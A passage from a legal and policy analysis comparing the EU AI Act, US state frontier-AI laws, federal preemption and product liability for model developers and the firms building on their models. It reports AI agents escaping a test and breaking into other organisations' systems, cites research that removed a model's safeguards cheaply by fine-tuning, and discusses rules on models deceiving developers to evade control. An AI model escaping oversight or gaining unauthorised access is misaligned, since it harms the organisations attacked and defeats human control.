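The EU's AI Act gives model developers legal duties whether or not any bank depends on them. It also covers the companies that build products on their models and the organisations that use those products. DORA mainly concerns whether a service keeps running, but the AI Act also covers what a product does when it is running normally. Laufer and colleagues' theory recommends regulating both developers and application builders, and the Act does this unevenly. Most developers have to do little more than provide information, while the application builder is responsible for the safety of the whole product.

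EU legislators passed the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), often called the Digital Omnibus. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, combines the original Act with the amendments.

### Who owes what

| Company | Main duties | Enforceable from |
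|---|---|---|
| Developer of any general-purpose model | Document the model for the authorities, inform application builders, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2026 |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | 2 August 2026 |
| Builder of a high-risk system, such as a hiring or lending tool | Manage risks, test and document the system, make human oversight possible, monitor it after sale | 2 December 2027 |
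| Deployer of such a system | Follow the builder's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |

Article 53 applies to every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Almost all of its requirements concern information. Developers must describe their models accurately, but Article 53 does not require them to make the models safer or fix faults. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk.

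Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Developers of these models must carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to make their own models misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find.

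It is unclear whether an unfair hiring or lending decision could count as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among these risks, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, and one biased model could bias hundreds of products in the same way. But the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models discriminate too. A developer could therefore argue that ordinary bias falls outside Article 55, which would leave it with only its duties to inform.

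Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Most large Western developers signed the code that summer, though xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

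The transparency chapter is the most useful part for application builders. Signatories promise to answer builders' requests for more information about a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The 2026 regulation describes the Act's codes as having "limited legal effect", and a developer that follows one is not legally presumed to have complied.

### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

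Suppose a French company builds a recruitment tool on an American developer's model, accessed through an API, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to rank job applicants. The French company doesn't know that the model ranks people with degrees from North African universities below equally qualified people with French degrees. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the French company will have to identify and reduce risks to applicants, including discrimination, before selling such a tool.

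Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum that the developer must tell the French company, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and size, and the technical means of connecting it to other software. The developer must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it prepared the data. A description such as "public web pages, filtered for quality" might meet that requirement, but the company would learn nothing from it about North African degrees.

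The authorities are entitled to more information about a model than builders are. Article 53 requires the developer to document its evaluation results for the authorities, and Annex XI adds the developer's methods for detecting bias in the training data. The minimum list of information for builders includes neither, although the builder is the one that must prevent discrimination.

A builder can still ask for more than the minimum. Under Article 53, the information must give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. A developer that knows its model undervalues certain degrees would struggle to defend withholding that fact. But it may withhold trade secrets, and it could describe the limitation so vaguely ("may reflect biases in the data") that the builder learns nothing. Article 53 does not require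 the developer to run hiring tests, and if it never looked for the problem, it has nothing to disclose.

Article 25 tries to fill this gap by requiring the builder of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply fully. The Act leaves the details to the two companies, though the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, may publish voluntary template contract terms. This could work well between companies of similar size, but Brown's point about small customers and large suppliers applies here too, because the developer can offer the French company standard terms and refuse to negotiate. The duty also covers open-weight models, whose developer may not know that a particular builder exists.

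Article 25 deals separately with customers that put a finished AI product to a high-risk use. If the supermarket chain stopped using the recruitment tool and had a general chatbot rank its applicants instead, the chain would take on the builder's duties. The chatbot's supplier would then have to help, which in Osborne Clarke's text includes providing documentation, known limitations and ways the product fails, and access for testing. That is more specific than anything builders are entitled to under Article 53. But the supplier doesn't have to provide any of it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough, so many suppliers will presumably include it.

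The French company's best protection is to run paired tests on the finished tool, using invented applications that differ only in the university. If invented data are not good enough, the 2026 amendments allow builders, deployers and model developers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must not pass the data to anyone else, so the French company could send the developer its test results but not the sensitive records. The amendments allow ordinary developers to do this work but do not require it.

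The supermarket chain must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them, and stop using the tool if it has reason to think the tool puts their rights at risk. A bank using the loan tool would also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it, which the Act does not generally require of private employers. If the chain discovers a serious incident, it must inform the French company first and then the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination could qualify. The Act does not require the chain to inform the developer, even though the developer may be the only company able to repair the model.

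A rejected applicant would have to seek compensation mainly under equality law, because the EU's product liability rules do not treat discrimination as damage.

### When changing a model makes a company its developer

A company that changes a model can become the developer of the changed version and take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the guidelines use whether the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

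Suppose the French company switches to an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 50 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The original training therefore took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold for a modifier at about 10²⁵.

The company fine-tunes the model on 100,000 old job applications of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times. This comes to 600 million tokens and about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/28,000 of the threshold. The company would need about 2.8 billion job applications to cross the threshold this way. A company that trained the model on another 20 trillion tokens would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40% of the original training compute, and would become the developer of the new version. Very few application builders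 could afford that much training.

A company building on a closed model may not know how much computation the original training took. In that case, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. If a company becomes the developer of a model without systemic risk, it has to document only its own changes.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that rules for the original developer alone may fail, because companies that fine-tune a model can make it more capable or damage its safety features. Computing power is a doubtful measure for deciding which of these companies to regulate, because removing safety training takes very little of it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues overcame the safeguards of OpenAI's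 GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken the safeguards, though to a lesser extent, and a builder might never notice.

The missing rule on modifiers matters less for the recruitment tool, because from December 2027 the French company will be responsible for the whole tool as its builder, including any damage that its own fine-tuning does. The gap matters more when someone strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model and publishes the result for general use. That person has probably not built a high-risk system and has used far too little computation to meet the Commission's indicator. The Act's bans on certain harmful practices still apply, but they cover only a few uses.

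Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect that governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting what customers can change. They would also consider rules for modifiers that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They do not conclude that every modifier should have a developer's duties, because modifiers are numerous and varied, and regulating all of them could be impractical and discourage useful work.

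The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to consider risks from how others use their models. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own servers can screen the training examples and test the resulting model, but one that releases the weights can only check beforehand how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

Hacker and colleagues propose treating a firm as a developer if it removes a model's safety layers. This rule seems better targeted than a computing threshold, because it would cover a 20-cent attack and exclude most routine fine-tuning. Regulators would find it harder to apply, since they would have to test the model before and after the change, whereas computation is fairly easy to estimate. The Commission could adopt a similar rule without new legislation, because its figure of one third is only an indicator and its underlying test includes changes in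 systemic risk.

### Who supervises the tool

The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Under Regulation 2026/1744, it also has exclusive authority over a product built on such a model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the other products, along with certain products whose model was developed within the same group. These exceptions are AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI used in critical infrastructure or the courts, and systems provided by law enforcement bodies, border authorities or financial institutions.

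| Product | Who supervises its builder |
|---|---|
| Recruitment tool built on another company's model | National authority |
| Recruitment tool built by the model's developer | AI Office |
| Recruitment feature on a designated very large platform | AI Office |
| Medical device built by the model's developer | National authority |
| Loan tool that a bank builds on its own model | National financial supervisor |

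In all five cases, the AI Office would supervise the model if it is a general-purpose model on the EU market. National authorities generally supervise the deployer, unless the deployer belongs to the same group as the builder.

If the American developer bought the French company, supervision of the recruitment tool would move from France to the AI Office, even if the tool had not changed. This makes some sense because the AI Office could examine the model and the tool together. But a French authority may know more about French employment practice, and it could no longer take the lead. It could ask the AI Office to assess the tool, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it would use its powers.

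As long as the companies remain separate, the French authority supervises the tool. If it suspects discrimination, it can demand the French company's documentation and full access to the data used to develop the tool. The company can hand over its own test results and fine-tuning data, but it has never had the developer's training data. The authority may then go to the developer, which must cooperate with national authorities.

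If a national authority still can't get the information it needs to finish its investigation, Article 75(3) allows it to ask the AI Office. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. This improves on the American arrangements for banks and hospitals, where a sector regulator has no comparable agency to ask. If authorities in France, Germany and Spain all asked about the same model in one month, the AI Office would also be well placed to notice the pattern, which could reveal a common cause.

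The procedure covers only high-risk systems, and the AI Office decides which information is relevant. It is of little use if the developer never tested for the problem. Even if the Office finds something useful, confidentiality rules restrict what the French authority can pass on to the builder.

The French authority can order the builder to correct or withdraw the tool, usually within 15 working days. In that time the builder could hide university names from the model, try a different model or stop selling the tool, but it could not retrain the developer's model. The Act will therefore leave this builder in much the same position that Reed and colleagues criticised.

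*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights and source code, and to everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and can make the developer turn off logging so that the company can't watch the evaluation. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

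These powers could give the AI Office the missing information without giving it to the builder. If undervaluing the degrees is not a systemic risk, the AI Office can probably make the developer describe the problem properly, but probably not retrain the model.

The Act lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation about a high-risk system through the authority that supervises it. If the documents don't settle whether the system discriminates, these bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests. For the recruitment tool, a well-designed paired test might show more about discrimination than several hundred pages on the model's architecture.

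### Developers first, builders later

The duties for model developers began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment and lending were also due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators made these changes mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, members passed the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

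So for 16 months the EU has enforceable rules for the American developer but no high-risk rules for the French company's tool, although equality and data-protection law still apply to the tool. Most of finance and health care has the reverse problem. The EU's order is probably safer, since a rule for the developer alone made products safer in Laufer and colleagues' worked example.

But the delay also weakens the developer's duties. It postpones Article 25's contract requirement, so the developer does not yet have to agree with the French company on technical access. Article 53 requires the developer to give builders enough information to meet their own duties under the Act, but most of those duties have not begun. A developer asked for detailed bias results today could therefore reply that the builder does not need them yet.

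Many tools will escape the high-risk duties for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before December 2027 must comply only if their builders substantially modify them after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The French company therefore has a reason to launch its tool in November 2027 and change it as little as possible afterwards.

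The French company may not control that choice. If the American developer retires the old model in 2028, the company will have to move to a new one, and a regulator could well regard this as a significant change to the tool's design. The developer's decision would then trigger the builder's duties, perhaps at a few months' notice. The regulation does not address this case. A builder with its own copy of an open-weight model could avoid the problem, but it might keep using an outdated model to stay exempt.

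Medical device manufacturers may end up with fewer duties under the Act, and those duties may also apply later. By August 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit the overlapping parts of the Act. These include Article 25, so the Commission would need to check that device law gives manufacturers an equivalent claim on their model suppliers.

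### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, found the Office very cooperative before August but thinks it now expects developers to have their documents ready.

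The AI Office's first known investigations concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. Over the summer, one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office's requests to the most advanced developers cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* mentions that on 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its outside experts about loss of control.

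The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts the tests. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires developers to address risks from a model's development. An agent that breaks out of a laboratory test into a real company's systems does not fit easily under either rule. Whether the Act applies will affect how closely the AI Office can examine developers' work before release, including any tests for bias.

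The AI Office can impose strong penalties for a breach. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also points out that central enforcement avoids the delays that 27 national authorities have caused in data protection. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A recall would disrupt every product built on the model, so the threat is more believable for a dangerous model than for one that undervalues some degrees.

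None of the enforcement made public so far concerns a developer that withheld information from an application builder. Since the summer, builders have been able to complain to the European Commission through the process described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must identify themselves, give reasons, and provide enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small builder might still hesitate to report the company whose model its product depends on.

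Only builders can use this channel, which excludes the supermarket chain and the rejected applicant. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone but does not accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The supermarket chain would have to persuade the French company to complain on its behalf. A bank that builds its own loan tool on a developer's model counts as a builder, so it could complain directly.

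The AI Office is small for the work it now has. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that, before its enforcement powers began, the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Digital Omnibus has since made it the sole supervisor of many finished products as well as of the models. The new law requires "adequate resources" for the Office but gives no figure. The safety unit will probably have little time for a product such as a recruitment tool when AI agents are breaking into other companies' systems.

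That work falls mostly to the national authorities. The European Commission acknowledged in August that enforcement would depend on member states designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources. The authorities have until December 2027 to hire people who can test a recruitment tool. They will also need people who know enough about the underlying models to write a useful request to the AI Office, since the answer comes 30 days later and is likely to be vague if the request is.

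## US state laws: duties placed directly on model developers

No federal statute puts general safety duties on the companies that train general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that puts such duties on the largest of these companies. These laws deal with catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, so they have almost no bearing on a loan tool that marks down certain surnames. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that came much closer to what a bank would need, but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

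### Which developers the three laws cover

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws borrow heavily from California's. Long passages of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are nearly identical.

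All three apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall only on "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model to make a loan tool is well outside the definition, at least in New York, which counts only the computation the company itself used. A well-funded laboratory with hardly any sales is also exempt from the heavier duties, even if it is training a very capable model.

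A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The laws don't set a required level of safety, but the developer must follow the framework it writes, which gives it a reason to promise as little as possible. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report listing the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments. A hospital might learn from this report that the developer doesn't intend the model for diagnosis, but the report doesn't have to include how often the model gets drug names wrong.

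| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
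| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The bill that Newsom vetoed had a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls "aggressive". New York and Illinois have since adopted the same deadline.

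Illinois requires an annual audit by someone with no financial interest in the developer, who checks whether the developer has complied with the state's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid note-taking, and the state receives a redacted report. Nobody has to judge whether the framework is any good. The audit should still catch a developer that publishes one procedure and follows another, which California and New York have no easy way to discover.

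The penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3% of its revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the New York and Illinois laws penalize only large developers for failing to do so. Neither law lets an injured person sue for a violation.

### Three failures tested against the definitions

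The laws define a catastrophic risk by its size and by what the model does. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
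- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A developer must report harm that results from a catastrophic risk. It must also report tampering with a model's weights, theft of the weights, or loss of control of a model if the incident causes death or injury. Even if no one is hurt, the developer must report any case in which a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

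If a model gave a terrorist expert-level help in making a nerve agent, and 80 people were seriously hurt when the terrorist released it, the developer would have to report it. Legislators had this kind of case in mind. If the police arrested the terrorist the day before the release, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because no harm occurred. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report a hacking attack. If an attacker directed the model step by step while it shut down a hospital network, and 80 patients died, the developer could argue that the model had been under human supervision throughout. This gap is strange, because a criminal's supervision does not make an attack less harmful.

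If an update made the clinical-notes tool write "milligrams" when the doctor said "micrograms", 80 patients in several hospitals might receive a dangerous overdose. The harm would be large enough if the overdoses counted as a single incident, but the model would have done none of the three things on the list. It would not have helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control. Murder and assault generally require a guilty state of mind, and a nurse who reads the note before giving the drug is arguably a form of human oversight. A hospital might call the episode a loss of control, a term that the New York and Illinois laws leave undefined, but a model that makes a mistake in its assigned job hasn't obviously escaped anyone's control. On this reading, the episode would fall outside the list even if 8,000 patients were harmed.

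The biased loan tool doesn't meet any part of the definition, because nobody is injured and a refused loan is not damage to property. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most other state AI laws and proposals do focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California has since sued OpenAI over it. The break-in would be a borderline case for reporting. It would not count as a loss of control because it injured nobody. OpenAI would have to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

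The laws concentrate on catastrophes for good reason, since no rule for banks or hospitals would stop a model from helping people make weapons. But the laws do not address a model's ordinary failures. The developer still has no safety floor for lending or dosing, so the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues describe remains possible.

### Whether a report can reach a bank or health regulator

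An incident report can reach the banking regulator if an official decides to send it. The Illinois agencies may pass reports to the federal government or to "appropriate State agencies", and California's law has a similar provision. New York's office may send them to other government bodies at its discretion (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). None of these laws requires the official to tell the banking regulator, or requires the regulator to act on the report. New York and Illinois also exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a hospital couldn't get one through a public records request in those states.

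New York's arrangement looks the most useful for finance. The Department of Financial Services already supervises state-chartered banks and insurers, so the office that receives developers' reports will be under the same superintendent as the bank examiners. Each large developer must also give the office the names of people who will answer government inquiries. An examiner who suspected that a fault in a loan tool came from the underlying model would at least have someone to contact. However, the developer only has to answer inquiries relating to the RAISE Act, and could reply that the Act doesn't cover lending bias.

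The office can write rules requiring more reporting, as long as they fit the Act's purpose. It could plausibly require reports of near misses, such as the foiled nerve agent attack. Requiring bias test results would be hard to justify, because the legislature's stated concern was catastrophic risk. The main obstacle for sector regulators is therefore the definition of an incident. The laws allow reports to be shared widely enough, but the faults that a bank or health regulator most needs to hear about fall outside that definition and so will never be reported.

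### Colorado's attempt to divide the duties

Colorado's 2024 law required both developers and deployers of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people, including those on loans, jobs, housing, insurance and health care. The law also specified what developers had to tell deployers.

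For the loan tool, the application builder would have had to give the bank documents describing the kinds of data used in training, the tool's known limitations, and how the builder had tested for discrimination. The bank would have used them in an annual impact assessment. The bank would also have had to tell applicants about the tool, explain refusals, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. If the builder discovered that the tool had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to inform the state's attorney general and every bank known to be using the tool. The three catastrophic-risk laws contain no such duty to warn customers.

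These duties were weakest for developers of general-purpose models. They applied to developers of high-risk systems, and a company that had trained a general-purpose model could argue that it had never made a lending system. The company that built the lending system on that model might then have had to describe training data it had never seen, though the law would have given it a strong reason to ask the model's developer about the data.

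Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but said he worried that it could hamper innovation and add to a patchwork of state rules. He also objected that it regulated discriminatory results even when they were unintended. Businesses complained about the paperwork. Legislators tried to rewrite the law in a special session in August 2025, but developers and deployers could not agree on how to share liability. The legislature instead delayed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

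The federal government objected as well. In a December 2025 order, the president suggested that Colorado's law might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled on the suits. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

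A notice that AI was involved might help a rejected applicant complain, but it doesn't help the bank find out why the model marks her down for her surname. The dispute over liability also suggests why so few legislatures have tried to divide these duties in detail. Any division gives at least one well-organised industry a reason to oppose the bill.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The administration has since tried other ways to limit these laws. The December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.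 In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law preempts, or overrides, a law like Colorado's to the extent that the state law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

As EPIC says, a president cannot repeal a state law by order, but federal pressure can work even without the legal power to preempt. A Utah bill to regulate frontier AI failed in the state senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

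The White House's March 2026 framework would bar state rules on AI development without creating a new federal regulator. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have blocked some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption, and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded Trahan to do so. In July they introduced the part about developers in the House as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would replace some of the state duties on developers with a federal one.

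The bill would go further than the state laws in several ways. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers could no longer set their own minimum. Large developers would need annual compliance audits. Licensed outside organisations would also assess whether the very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, had taken adequate precautions. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which will be hard to measure.

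The bill defines a "large" developer partly by spending, so it would cover some laboratories with little revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk is much the same as the states', except that it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. That addition probably covers the supervised attack on the hospital network, but the wrong doses and the biased loans would remain outside the definition. The bill would also make any loss of control reportable, whether or not someone is hurt, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports.

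In exchange, the July text would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and enforce their general laws. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The bill would still have to pass both chambers, and Democrats will control the House from January. It would also need the president's signature, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

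### One national rule or several state ones

The argument for a national rule is fairly strong for catastrophic risks. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, and a released pathogen would not stay within one state. Judging whether a model could help make a weapon takes rare expertise, some of it classified, and it makes little sense for each state's emergency management agency to try to recruit people who have it. Fifty different reporting forms would also cost developers money without making anyone safer.

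So far, though, frontier developers mostly don't face a patchwork of conflicting state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions in the three laws nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". New York and Illinois can also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own, and Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if that law also required audits.

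Supporters of state action can point out that states have acted while Congress has not. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation while the federal debate is stalled. States can also improve on each other's work. Illinois added audits to California's approach within a year, and the federal bill now includes audits too. A weak national law that blocked stronger state laws would end that process, and at least one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

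For banks and hospitals, the wording of the preemption clause may matter more than who enforces the rules on catastrophes. Suppose a state tried to revive part of Colorado's idea by requiring model developers to warn application builders about known bias. Under floor preemption, the state would have a good case that its law was more protective than the federal one. Under the July text, a developer could argue that the warning was a new obligation on risk transparency. If a court agreed, the state could not require the warning, and the federal law would not require it either.

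## Lawsuits against the supplier of a model

A patient harmed by a diagnostic tool can sue the company that trained the model inside it, even if health regulators have no power over that company. Courts apply general duties that cover almost every business, so a judge doesn't first have to decide whether the model is a medical device or whether its developer is a critical supplier. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) suggests that liability may be one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm, because a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to test its model before release.

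Laufer and colleagues left this incentive out of their game, but adding damages to the worked example shows roughly how large they would have to be to change the developer's choice. With a floor of 0.49 on the downstream firm alone, the developer gained by doing no safety work. It would no longer gain by doing none if each unit of safety in the finished product also saved it more than 0.46 in damages. That amount is nearly as much as the 0.5 in revenue it earns from each unit. If only one victim in ten won a claim, the harm itself would have to be ten times as large.

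### When the maker of a part is liable

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. In a strict product liability claim, she has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained American law's special rule for companies that make only part of a product. A component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It may also be liable for a component that worked properly, if it was substantially involved in integrating the component into the design of the finished product and the integration made the product dangerous. The rule comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that not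 every state follows.

Suppose the emergency-department tool attributes a woman's heart attack to anxiety because its model learned that association in training. The patient could argue that the model was a defective component. The developer would probably reply that it sells a general tool, never offered it for diagnosis, and isn't responsible for another company's decision to use it that way. American courts have often accepted this kind of argument from sellers of raw materials and multi-purpose parts. The argument would be less convincing from a developer that advertised its model's scores on medical exams.

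It would be even harder to show that the developer helped design the tool if the developer only sold access through a standard API. The Florida court cited an earlier case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and even that did not count as substantial participation. The patient would have a better case if the developer's engineers had fine-tuned the model on emergency records and helped write the tool's instructions. This gives developers a reason not to help medical customers make their products safer, since helping may expose them to more liability than refusing.

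The FDA exempts component makers from its quality rules, but that exemption doesn't stop patients from suing them. But liability can drive suppliers away. In the 1990s some materials companies stopped selling to makers of medical implants for fear of lawsuits, and in 1998 Congress shielded suppliers of implant materials and parts from most such claims. A large model developer might also decide that its medical customers weren't worth the risk.

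### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, and had become deeply attached to one of them.

Google didn't run the app, but the complaint alleged that it had invented and first built the underlying model. According to the complaint, the company's founders had developed an earlier language model, LaMDA, while working at Google, which refused to release it to the public in 2021 on safety and fairness grounds. They left to start their own company, and Google later supplied it with cloud computing. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model, and rehired the founders.

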